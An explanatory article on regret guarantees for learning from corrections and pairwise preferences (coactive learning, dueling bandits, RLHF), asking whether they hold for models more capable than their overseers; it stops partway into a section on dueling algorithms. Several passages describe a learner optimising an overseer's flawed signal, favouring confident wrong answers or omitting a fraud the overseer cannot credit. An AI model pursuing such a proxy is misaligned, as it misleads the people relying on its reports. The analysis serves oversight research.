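# Learning guarantees from "better, not best" feedback, and whether they hold for models more capable than their overseers

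## What an overseer can tell a learner, and what a guarantee promises

Learning from "better, not best" feedback is a branch of machine learning in which an overseer improves the algorithm's output or picks the better of two outputs, without supplying a correct answer or a grade. For example, a bank director might ask an AI system for a report on whether to lend to a shipping company. The director can delete a paragraph that counts the same revenue twice, and can often tell which of two drafts is more useful. But the director could not write the best possible report, and might score the same draft 70 out of 100 on Monday and 80 on Thursday.

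In this arrangement the director is the overseer, who supplies the feedback, and the AI system is the learner. Computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions about the overseer, a learner can get close to the best possible performance from this kind of feedback alone. Some of the early results concern search engines and film recommendations, where users know what they like. Developers now use similar feedback to train language models, some of which do parts of their work better than skilled people do. Whether the guarantees carry over to a learner more capable than its overseer depends on the assumptions, some of which hold up better than others in that case.

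### Four powers of an overseer

An overseer might be able to produce the best output, produce one better than the learner's, recognise the better of two outputs, or score an output reliably. Each ability suits a different learning problem.

| What the overseer can do | What the learner receives | The learning problem |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the best output | The best output itself | Supervised learning |
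| Produce a better output | An improved version of the learner's output | Coactive learning |
| Recognise the better of two | A choice between two outputs | Dueling bandit |
| Score reliably | A number for the output shown | Multi-armed bandit |

"Better, not best" covers the two middle rows. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), which proposed coactive learning, makes the case for settling for this kind of feedback. Someone searching the web cannot write out the ideal ranking of all pages and would have trouble rating rankings consistently, but they improve rankings unintentionally whenever they search. If the engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, the engine can infer that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. That order is probably still not the best one, but it is an improvement, and the user provided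 it without seeing two rankings side by side.

Producing a better output and recognising the better of two are separate abilities, and a person can have either without the other. A copy editor can improve any page of two physics papers without knowing which paper is better. A reader of detective novels can tell which of two endings works even if they couldn't fix the other.

Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that the two settings differ in who picks the options. In a dueling bandit the algorithm picks both, while in coactive learning the user supplies one. An editor therefore only has to compare the draft with their own alternative, which is usually similar to it. Someone who chooses between two outputs doesn't have to produce anything, but has to compare whichever two the algorithm picks, and these may differ in many ways at once.

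The difference between editing and choosing matters a good deal once the learner becomes very capable. Editing works only while the overseer can improve the draft, and the overseer can't improve a strong enough draft. Past that point, the overseer can still choose between outputs as long as it can tell which is better. The overseer's ceiling for either ability is the utility at which it can no longer edit or choose, respectively.

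Even a simple choice between two options can be hard for experts, though. The AI company Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. The raters' first opinions matched those of researchers outside the rating group 53% of the time, which is about chance. The figure rose to 68% after the raters discussed their scores and the benchmark's builders kept only the confident ones.

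Choices between outputs are nonetheless a standard source of feedback for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's preferences, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then tune the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that RLHF teaches the model what a better response looks like, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on examples teaches it a specific response.

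### Utility and regret

A proof defines how well a learner does in terms of utility, the true value of an output by the standard that matters. Papers on language models call it reward. The learner never observes utility, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. A correction is evidence that the corrected version has higher utility than the draft, and a choice is evidence that the chosen output has higher utility than the other.

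Write U(x, y) for the utility of output y in answer to request x. In round t the learner receives a request xₜ and answers with yₜ, when the best answer would have been bₜ. The shortfall is U(xₜ, bₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ). Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over all rounds, and average regret divides the sum by the number of rounds T:

average regret = (1/T) × Σ [U(xₜ, bₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

Suppose the director asks for three reports. The best possible report would have utility 1 each time, and the learner's reports have utilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The shortfalls are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the regret is 0.8 and the average regret is about 0.27. Nobody in the bank could calculate these figures, because nobody there observes utility. The theorems are appealing because they limit regret even though neither the learner nor the overseer can measure it.

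In its weaker sense, convergence means that average regret shrinks towards zero over the rounds. In its stronger sense, it means that the learner's latest output approaches the best one. Neither requires the learner to work out the full utility function. Ranking the best output first is enough, even if the learner is badly wrong about how the other outputs compare.

### From utility to choices

People who choose between two outputs make mistakes, and a theory of choices has to describe them. It does so with a link function, a rule that turns the difference in utility between two options into the probability that the overseer prefers one of them. For an infallible overseer the link is a step: the better option wins every time, however small its lead. The usual choice for language models is the Bradley–Terry model, with which Lambert begins the chapter on reward models:

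P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

The log-odds of preferring A equal A's lead in utility. If A leads by 1, the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. If the two have equal utility, it is 50%.

The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding ten points to every output's utility would change nothing. The size of a point depends on how erratic the overseer is, because a lead of 1 is defined as the lead that wins 73% of the time. The learner therefore can't distinguish an overseer who chooses more haphazardly from one who sees less difference between the options.

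The formula assumes that raters often make mistakes when the options are close in value, rarely make them when the options are far apart, and are always more likely than not to choose the better option. Their mistakes therefore average out over enough repetitions. A rater who regularly prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one breaks this assumption. The model can fit this rater only as someone whose utility function values confidence above being right, and a learner that works as designed will learn to give confident answers.

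The remaining assumption, realizability, is that the learner can represent the true utility function. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features of the request and the output, and the learner has to find the weights. If the only features of a bank report were its length and the number of sources it cites, no set of weights could express a preference for correct arithmetic, and no amount of feedback would help. Large neural networks can represent far more functions than a weighted sum of hand-picked features can. Realizability therefore seems easier to satisfy as models grow, although a network that could represent the right function may still fail to find it.

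### Average regret of order 1/√T

For coactive learning with such a utility function, Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that a simple algorithm has average regret of order 1/√T, provided that each correction closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best output (they call this α-informative feedback). This means that average regret after T rounds is at most C/√T, for some constant C that does not depend on T. If C = 2 and the best report is worth 1 and a useless one 0, average regret is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and at most 0.02 after 10,000, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

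That rate is slow, but the same paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee a faster one in general, even if the user returns the best output every time instead of merely a better one.

The result is attractive for overseeing capable models because regret compares the learner's output with the best possible output, bₜ, whether or not the overseer could have written it. In theory, the director's small corrections can lead the learner to reports far better than any the director could produce, as long as the corrections keep meeting the condition.

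The bound still allows many failures. An average shortfall of 0.02 over 10,000 rounds is a total of 200, so 200 reports could be worthless if the other 9,800 were perfect, and the latest report could be one of the worthless ones. The permitted total grows over time in proportion to √T, and only the share of bad rounds has to shrink. This hardly matters for film recommendations, but an average is the wrong thing to bound when a system's single worst output could do great harm.

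The bound also depends on the constant C, which is larger when corrections close less of the gap, so the guarantee is loosest for the overseers who most need one. If C were 200 instead of 2, the bound would stay above 1 until round 40,000. The average shortfall on this scale cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem would rule out nothing before then.

The guarantee also depends on whose standard defines the best output. Shivaswamy and Joachims define utility as value to the user, and the learner's regret as its shortfall from what the user would value most. This is harmless for web search, where the user's own satisfaction is the standard that matters, but not for the bank. Suppose that an excellent report would expose a fraud in the shipping company's accounts, but the director cannot tell such a finding from a false alarm and gives no credit for it. The best report, according to the utility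 expressed in the director's feedback, need not mention the fraud, and a learner can reach zero regret while missing it every time. The proof would still be sound, but it would apply to the director's standard rather than the one the bank's shareholders needed. Lambert makes a similar point about RLHF in practice, where the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective" and developers have to restrain the model from pursuing it too far.

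### Models that outperform their overseers

In 2012 a learner more capable than its overseer was hardly a practical worry, but by late 2026 it had become one, at least for some kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation group METR, reported that models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

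A month earlier, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had compared models with experts at planning AI experiments, a skill known in the field as research taste. The model or the expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for both. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The baseline on each task was the best human attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

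A program can score every one of these tasks, which largely removes the problem of the weak overseer. A mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean needs no human rater, because software checks every step. Developers can train directly against such checks, which may be part of why progress has been so quick where they exist. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. Guarantees about human feedback matter for the remaining tasks, such as the loan report, a research plan or policy advice, which a person has to read and judge.

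The evidence that models have overtaken people at work of this sort is much thinner. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their tasks easy to verify. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores as they worked. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. On TASTE, the best model agreed with the benchmark's labels 60% of the time, while Anthropic puts human researchers' agreement at 77%. But TASTE measures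 only agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the raters would lose marks wherever the raters were wrong.

A model can do work better than an expert could, and the expert may still be able to judge it. Many people who could never have planned an experiment as well as Opus 5.5 can see from the results that the plan was good. An overseer's guarantee is at risk only when the overseer cannot judge the work, and none of these studies measured this directly.

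## Learning from improved versions of the learner's own output

Coactive learning theory is about how much a learner can gain from a long series of corrections like the bank director's. Shivaswamy and Joachims expanded their 2012 paper on the theory into *Coactive Learning* (2015), and later work on language models still builds on their short proof.

### How good a correction has to be

In each round the overseer replaces the learner's answer yₜ with an improved version zₜ. The learner never receives the best answer bₜ or a measure of how much better zₜ is than yₜ.

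Improvement alone is not enough for a guarantee. If the director only ever moved a comma, every report would get slightly better and the learner would discover nothing about lending. The α-informative condition therefore sets a minimum gain in proportion to the room for improvement:

U(xₜ, zₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α × [U(xₜ, bₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

for some fixed α above 0 and no greater than 1. With α = 1 the overseer always returns a best answer, and with α = 0.1 each correction closes at least a tenth of the gap. The required gain shrinks as the learner improves. If the best report is worth 1, then at α = 0.1 a draft worth 0.5 needs a correction that adds 0.05, and a draft worth 0.9 needs one that adds only 0.01. But the faults left in a good draft are usually harder to find, so a smaller requirement isn't necessarily an easier one.

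Real corrections will sometimes miss the mark. The amount by which one falls short is its slack, written ξₜ:

U(xₜ, zₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ) = α × [U(xₜ, bₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] − ξₜ

If α = 0.2 and a draft is 0.5 short of the best report, the director has to add 0.1. A correction that adds 0.04 has a slack of 0.06, and one that makes the report worse by 0.05 has a slack of 0.15. A correction that adds 0.3 has a slack of −0.2, and in the 2015 version of the theory this surplus offsets shortfalls in other rounds.

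Because the slack can take any value, the equation fits every possible overseer, including one who deliberately makes the reports worse. The theorem is useful only if the slack is small. The learner doesn't need to know α or the slack. The bound holds for every α, with the slack calculated to match, so we can use the α that gives the lowest bound.

### The preference perceptron

The algorithm assumes that utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known features. In symbols, U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of features and w* is the list of true weights. No one, including the overseer, knows w*. The length of φ(x, y), defined as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never more than R.

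The learner keeps its own weights w, which start at zero. In each round it does the following:

1. It shows the output yₜ with the highest score wₜ·φ(xₜ, y).
2. It receives the corrected output zₜ.
3. It adds the difference in features to its weights: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, zₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ).

For example, suppose a report has two features, the share of its figures that add up and its length on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner's current weights on them are 0.2 and 0.5. The learner produces a long draft with features (0.4, 0.8), which scores 0.48 under these weights. The director's version is shorter and more accurate, with features (0.7, 0.6), but scores only 0.44. Adding the difference in features, (0.3, −0.2), to the weights changes them to 0.5 and 0.3. The director's version now scores 0.53 and the draft 0.44, so the learner ranks them correctly. One update won't always reverse the order,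 but it always raises the score of the director's version relative to the draft's.

The preference perceptron adapts the perceptron, a classification algorithm from the 1950s, so that each time it needs only an answer better than its own rather than the correct one.

### Why the bound holds

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the preference perceptron satisfies

average regret ≤ (1/αT) × Σξₜ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

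where ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weights. The proof measures the learner's final weights in two ways, by their length and by how far they point in the direction of w*, and compares the results. Write dₜ for the difference in features that the learner adds in round t. The squared length of the weights changes as follows:

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ·dₜ + ‖dₜ‖²

The middle term is never positive. The learner showed the output with the highest score under wₜ, so the correction cannot score higher. This is the one place where the proof uses the learner's own argmax, its choice of the top-scoring output. The last term is at most 4R², since dₜ is the difference between two lists that are each no longer than R. The squared length therefore starts at zero and grows by at most 4R² per round, which gives

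‖w_final‖ ≤ 2R√T

The proof then multiplies the final weights by the true ones. The final weights are the sum of all the differences, so

w*·w_final = Σ w*·dₜ = Σ [U(xₜ, zₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

The second equality uses linear utility. Without it, adding up differences in features would reveal nothing about the total gain in utility. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their lengths, so

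Σ [U(xₜ, zₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

Finally, the α-informative condition replaces each gain on the left:

α × Σ [U(xₜ, bₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)] − Σξₜ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

Moving the slack to the right and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

The best answer bₜ appears only in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps show that the overseer's total improvement over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the overseer gradually finds less to fix. The α-informative condition is needed to conclude that little is left to fix. An overseer may also find less to fix because it has reached the limit of its own ability. In that case, the slack is α times the remaining gap, and the first term of the bound equals the regret that the bound is supposed to limit.

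### What the bound is worth in rounds

If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, utilities lie between −1 and 1. After 10,000 rounds without slack, the second term of the bound is 0.02 for an overseer with α = 1 and 0.2 for one with α = 0.1. The weaker overseer needs a million rounds to reach 0.02, which would be hard for a person reading loan reports to provide.

In practice the difference can be much smaller. Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users of a search engine and a film recommender at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Regret at α = 0.1 was higher than at α = 1, but by much less than a factor of ten. They point out that the simulated users often gave better corrections than the nominal α required.

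Slack has a more lasting effect, because extra rounds do not reduce its average. The bound also divides this average by α, so at α = 0.1, an average slack of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound however long training goes on.

Developers rarely update a large model after every correction. If they wait for k corrections each time, the second term grows by a factor of √k, so waiting for 100 makes it ten times as large. In the simulations, delaying updates hurt performance less than this formula suggests.

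The matching lower bound comes from a sequence of T requests, each of which depends on a feature that no other request uses. The only possible outputs are +1 and −1. Whichever the learner picks, the true weight on that feature has the opposite sign and size 1/√T. The overseer returns the other output, which is the best one, but this doesn't help with the next request, which depends on a new feature. The learner therefore loses 2/√T on every request. With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and α = 1, the upper bound is also 2/√T.

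The construction needs as many features as rounds. In 2015 Shivaswamy and Joachims left open whether an algorithm could do better when the number of features stays fixed.

### Erratic corrections and costly mistakes

An overseer doesn't have to improve every draft. Suppose six in ten of the director's corrections add 0.2 to a report's utility and the other four subtract 0.1, for an average gain of 0.08. If the drafts were 0.8 short of the best report, this feedback is α-informative in expectation, with α = 0.1. The same bound then holds for expected regret, the regret averaged over the overseer's random behaviour. The proof is the same as above, with expectations taken throughout. When Shivaswamy and Joachims mixed random outputs into their simulated feedback, regret still went to zero, and after enough rounds it was close to the regret with consistent feedback.

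This version allows for a director who is erratic, because better corrections of the same kind of passage can offset the bad ones. But if the director always deletes accurate warnings about currency risk, there are no better corrections to offset the harm, and those errors remain in the bound as slack.

An average can hide a few very bad outputs. Convex loss functions partly address this by penalizing each additional unit of shortfall at least as much as the previous one. For example, if the loss is the square of the shortfall, one shortfall of 1 produces ten times the total loss of ten shortfalls of 0.1.

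For convex losses with bounded slope, Shivaswamy and Joachims give a modified perceptron that takes smaller steps over time and keeps its weights within a fixed region. Without slack, its average loss approaches the lowest possible at the rate 1/√T, though with larger constants. With slack, the bound is stricter than before because negative slack counts as zero, so an excellent correction no longer makes up for a harmful one.

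The rate improves to log T / T for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. At T = 10,000, log T / T is about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for 1/√T. The algorithm that achieves this rate also tracks how the features vary together. Its bound grows in proportion to the number of features, and one step of each update takes time proportional to the cube of that number, which rules it out for a language model with billions of weights. The faster rate is consistent with the lower bound because that bound concerns the plain shortfall, which is not strongly convex.

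In simulations without noise, this algorithm did much better than the simpler one, but with noisy feedback the two performed almost equally well on web search.

### Why the number of possible outputs does not matter

The bound contains R, ‖w*‖, α, T and the slack, but not the number of outputs the learner could produce, which can be very large. Ten web pages can be ranked in more than three million ways, and there are far too many possible loan reports for a learner to find good ones by trial and error.

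In coactive learning, the overseer does the exploring. The director looks for a better report among the alternatives that come to mind, and the learner receives the one the director finds. Each correction gives the learner a direction in which utility rises. Shivaswamy and Joachims relate this to the known fact that an optimization method can reach the optimum without knowing the steepest direction, as long as its steps point partly the right way on average.

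The preference perceptron was compared with an algorithm for dueling bandits, which has to try changes at random. On simulated web searches, the perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what the dueling algorithm achieved in about 28,000, even though the dueling algorithm's settings were chosen in hindsight to suit it. The comparison shows how much corrections help the learner, but not how much effort they take from the overseer, because a simulated user finds better rankings without effort.

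The number of features doesn't appear in the bound either, but it can affect the bound through R. If each of N features ranges from −1 to 1, R can be as large as √N, so the guarantee is independent of the number of features only if the lengths don't grow with N. A variant of the algorithm that multiplies its weights instead of adding to them has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of N, which helps when few of the features matter.

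### Do people's corrections improve on what they were shown?

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this with data from an earlier study of web search, in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions each. They built a corrected ranking for each question by moving every result the student had clicked to the top of the original list. Five other students then ranked the results by relevance, giving a measure of utility separate from the clicks.

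The corrected ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On the remaining 30% or so, the two were equally good, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. A learner can recognise those cases and skip them.

The study supports the basic assumption that corrections are usually improvements. It didn't estimate α, which would have required knowing the best possible ranking for each query.

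Without the students' knowledge, the researchers made Google's results worse for some of them, reversing the top ten for about a third and swapping the top two for another third. Clicks still yielded mostly accurate corrections. Shivaswamy and Joachims suggest that a worse list makes good pages harder to find but is also easier to improve on. The study did not test the opposite case, in which a learner more capable than its overseer produces a draft that is very hard to improve on.

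In one of their simulations, the simulated users inspected either the first 10 results or the first 25, then moved the five with the best relevance labels to the top. Regret was slightly higher when they inspected 25. The labels contained errors, and a longer search gave the users more chances to pick a page whose label overstated its relevance. Asking overseers to try harder can therefore produce worse feedback when their standards are unreliable.

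### Learners and experts that can search only nearby

The proof assumes the learner can find its own top-scoring output, which is often impossible. A delivery company that wants the shortest route through 50 towns has far too many routes to check, even if it knows the length of every road. Its dispatcher may also only be able to swap a few stops at a time.

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) adapted the theory to such problems. The learner only has to find a solution that no single small change would improve according to its current weights. The expert makes a series of small changes, each raising utility by at least a fixed amount κ, until no such change is left. The analysis also requires the learner to prefer its own solution to the expert's final one. If it doesn't, it can use an earlier solution from the expert's series in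 place of the final one.

The expert's effort is measured by the number of changes they make. For the ordinary perceptron, the average number of changes per problem over T problems is at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T). A cost-sensitive version, which takes bigger steps after problems that needed more changes, has a bound of 4R²‖w*‖²/(κ²T), which shrinks faster as T grows. Multiplying this bound by T gives a limit on the total number of changes that doesn't depend on T. With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the expert makes at most 400 changes in total under the cost-sensitive version, whether there are a thousand problems or a million. If the expert also makes mistakes, both bounds have extra terms.

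The expert's effort can fall without the solution getting better. When the dispatcher stops making changes, no small change to the route would help much, but a completely different route might be far shorter. Goetschalckx and colleagues gave up the comparison with the best possible output in exchange for weaker assumptions about the learner and the expert. That comparison was the main reason to want such a guarantee for a learner more capable than its overseer.

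The cost-sensitive version did best in most of the simulations but worst on noise-free problems with several travelling salespeople, possibly because the first few problems needed many changes and pushed its weights too far.

### From weighted sums to language models

A language model's judgment of a text is not a weighted sum of hand-picked features. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, replaced the perceptron in the theorem with any algorithm that learns from pairs. Such an algorithm produces a scoring function, and the learner shows the output with the highest score. The ranking loss for a pair is the difference in utility between the two outputs, counted as positive if the function scores the worse one at least as high and negative if it scores the better one higher. If L is the total ranking loss over T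 rounds, then

average regret ≤ (1/αT) × Σξₜ + L/(αT)

The proof is short. The learner always shows its top-scoring output, so it never scores the correction above its own draft. The ranking loss in each round therefore equals how much the correction improved the draft, and the α-informative condition converts this improvement into a bound on regret. For a linear perceptron, L is at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which gives the original theorem.

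The theorem doesn't show that L, the sum of the overseer's improvements, grows slowly for neural networks. The perceptron proof showed this for perceptrons, but Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that we shouldn't expect a similar formula for deep networks. Their theorem guarantees low regret if training makes the overseer's corrections dwindle, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

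They built an algorithm called CoRLL to find out. The model samples one or more responses and shows the overseer the one it scores highest. The overseer returns an improved version, and the algorithm updates the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model.

Tucker and colleagues used a second language model as the overseer because human corrections would have cost too much. They had already trained it on human preference data for each task, and they defined utility by its implicit preferences. For each draft, the overseer wrote five responses and returned the worst of those that were better than the draft. In other runs, it only rewrote the draft's last few words.

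The learner was a 7-billion-parameter model for summarizing Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter model for answering as a helpful assistant. GPT-4 compared each trained model's outputs with those of the same model before training. On summaries, it chose the CoRLL-trained model's output 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on choices between two of its own outputs. On the assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%.

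The runs most relevant to a capable learner required the overseer to answer even when it could not improve the draft. If all five of its responses were worse than the draft, it returned the best of them as an improvement. These mislabeled pairs became more common as the learner improved, rising above 35% on summaries and above 45% on the assistant task. Even so, the final win rates were about the same as with clean feedback. This may be because the overseer's best failed attempt was often only slightly worse than the draft, so each wrong label did little harm.

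But the overseer was the stronger model in all of these experiments. It had the training that the learner lacked, and because its preferences defined utility, its standard could not be wrong. The learner also saw a better model's writing in the corrections, whereas the model trained on choices saw only its own outputs. This probably explains part of CoRLL's lead, and the benefit would shrink or vanish if the learner already wrote better than its overseer. The experiments therefore show that a language model can catch up with a better one through modest corrections, but not that it can overtake its overseer.

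### Learning from the edits users make anyway

People routinely correct the output of writing and coding assistants without thinking of it as feedback. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers can use logs of these corrections, which contain requests, responses and edited versions. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original (as in coactive learning), or to reduce the amount of editing users do.

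Their theory describes the user by probabilities instead of a minimum improvement. It assumes a balance equation:

P(user turns y into y′) / P(user turns y′ into y) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

Here π* is the optimal model, and π*(y) is the probability that it writes y. If the optimal model is three times as likely to write y′ as y, the user is three times as likely to change y to y′ as to change y′ to y. Misra and colleagues derive from this equation that the pairs in the logs follow the Bradley–Terry model.

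The theory also assumes that the user has some chance γ of turning any draft into the optimal response. One pass of editing then leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the distance between the learner's outputs and the optimal model's. With γ = 0.1, at most 90% of the distance remains after one pass and about 10% after 22 passes. As in coactive learning, the theory needs realizability, meaning that the developer's set of possible models must include the optimal one.

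The three ways of using the logs have different weaknesses:

- Imitation leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The model learns to write what users produce after a single pass of editing, which may still be far from optimal if γ is small.
- Preference training can get as close to the optimal model as desired and doesn't depend on γ. It needs good coverage, meaning that the logged pairs must allow accurate comparisons between the models under consideration.
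- Learning the cost doesn't need the balance equation, but it works well only if the cost function is simple and the original model already gives reasonable probability to the responses that the optimal model would write.

If the developer can keep collecting edits, they can avoid the lasting error by repeating the imitation in rounds. In each round, the model trains on users' edits of its latest outputs, then produces new outputs for them to edit. Total regret grows roughly as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret falls at about the same rate as for the preference perceptron.

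The assumption about γ may hold even for an overseer who could never write the best report. The "optimal" model here is the one that minimizes the expected amount of editing while staying close to the original model, and the director may well be able to write a report that they would leave unedited. But the guarantee then concerns only how little the director changes, so a false paragraph that looks right does not count against the model.

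Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on summaries and emails, again with a language model as the user. Each type of source text came with hidden style preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. A thorough user edited drafts to meet all of these preferences, and a partial user attended to only some each time. The table shows how much the thorough user edited summaries written after training, as a proportion of their length.

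| Training method | Trained on the thorough user's edits | Trained on the partial user's edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones. In theory, preference training is less sensitive to γ, and it did beat imitation on partial edits. With thorough edits, however, it produced worse summaries than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before measuring. Combining the two methods worked best on summaries, but on emails preference training alone was as good or better.

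The user was a model with 32 billion parameters, and the learner had 8 billion. The main pattern held when a different model, with 70 billion parameters, acted as the user in the tests. In both cases the user had the written list of preferences and could check every draft against it.

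## Learning from noisy choices between two options

The theory of dueling bandits covers overseers who choose between two drafts instead of correcting one. If neither loan report mentions the shipping company's leases, the director can't bring them up by choosing between the reports, but could by correcting one. The learner therefore has to explore for itself, by showing the overseer outputs whose value it doesn't yet know.

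### Two options, two kinds of regret

In each round, the learner receives a request and shows the overseer two options, A and B. The overseer prefers A with probability σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ is the link function, usually that of the Bradley–Terry model. The learner finds out which option the overseer preferred, but not by how much.

Researchers define the regret of a round in two main ways:

- Average regret is the mean shortfall of the two options, U(best) − [U(A) + U(B)]/2.
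- Weak regret is the shortfall of the better option alone, U(best) − max[U(A), U(B)].

Both are then summed over all rounds. The "average" is over the two options, not the rounds, so "pair regret" is a clearer name.

Suppose the best report is worth 1 and the learner shows reports worth 0.9 and 0.3. The pair regret is 0.4 and the weak regret is 0.1. Weak regret makes sense if the director uses the better report and throws the other away. But under the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 0.6 between the two, the director would pick the better report only 65% of the time. On average, the report the director keeps falls short of the best by about 0.31, which is closer to the pair regret.

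A learner that has found the best option can show it twice and have no regret. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) note in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that the learner then effectively stops gathering information, because a choice between identical options is a coin toss. To learn anything, it has to show at least one option that might be worse.

### Finding the best of K options

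The theory began with a fixed list of K options. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues give the example of a company's new search engine, which has to use users' clicks to find the best of K ways to rank the company's documents. The engine merges two rankings into one list, and the clicks show which ranking the user prefers.

Yue and colleagues measured regret in chances of winning instead of utility. An option's shortfall is the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half. Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, works as follows:

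1. Pick a champion at random and compare it with each of the other options in turn, over and over.
2. Drop any option that the champion has beaten often enough to rule out luck.
3. If an option beats the champion that convincingly, make it the new champion and drop every option that was losing to the old one.
4. When only one option is left, show it against itself in all remaining rounds.

The expected regret is at most of order (K/ε) × log T, where ε is the best option's edge over the runner-up. Detecting an edge of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons, and each adds about ε to the regret, so ruling out one option adds about 1/ε. The factor log T arises because a wrong conclusion could add regret in every remaining round. Its probability therefore has to stay below about 1/T, which multiplies the number of comparisons by about log T.

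Up to a constant factor, the formula gives a total regret of about 1,400 after a million rounds and 1,800 after a hundred million, with ten options and an edge of 0.1. Average regret per round therefore falls much faster than 1/√T.

Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. An algorithm that works whichever option is best must be able to detect when an option that looks slightly worse is actually the best. Each comparison provides only about ε² units of information, and the total needed grows with log T. The algorithm therefore has to show each inferior option about log T/ε² times, and it loses at least ε each time.

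A knockout tournament would also find the best option, but its regret could be very high. Separating two poor options that are almost equal takes a great many comparisons, and users see poor results in every one. Interleaved Filter avoids this by comparing poor options with the champion and dropping them quickly.

Later work relaxed some of Interleaved Filter's requirements. The algorithm in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) does not require T in advance, as Interleaved Filter does. Interleaved Filter also requires win probabilities to follow a single ranking in a regular way. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) notes that real preferences often lack this regularity, and that most earlier algorithms either needed extra assumptions or had regret of order K² log T.

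### Options described by features

Listing K options works for ten search rankings but not for loan reports, because there are far too many possible reports to list. Researchers therefore describe each option by d features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of them, as the preference perceptron does. A choice between two reports then gives evidence about every report with similar features.

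*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reports that several algorithms for this setting have regret of order κd√T. The constant κ depends on the link function and can be very large. The logarithmic bound no longer applies, because the options change with every request and the best may be only slightly better than the second best.

In the worst case, weak regret is no easier to reduce than pair regret, even though the learner could use one of its two options purely for exploring. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) proved that no algorithm can guarantee weak regret below order d√T when each feature can range from −1 to 1.

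The factor d arises because a dueling learner has to explore to find out which changes raise utility. The perceptron gets this information from corrections, so its bound has no d if the feature and weight vectors have bounded length. Shrinking d/√T to the same level as 1/√T takes d² times as many rounds, or 10,000 times as many for 100 features. This fits with the web search simulations of Shivaswamy and Joachims, in which the perceptron learned far faster than a dueling algorithm.

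### Picking a promising option and an informative rival

One way to explore is the algorithm SI-CDB, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, proposed in September 2026. In each round it does the following:

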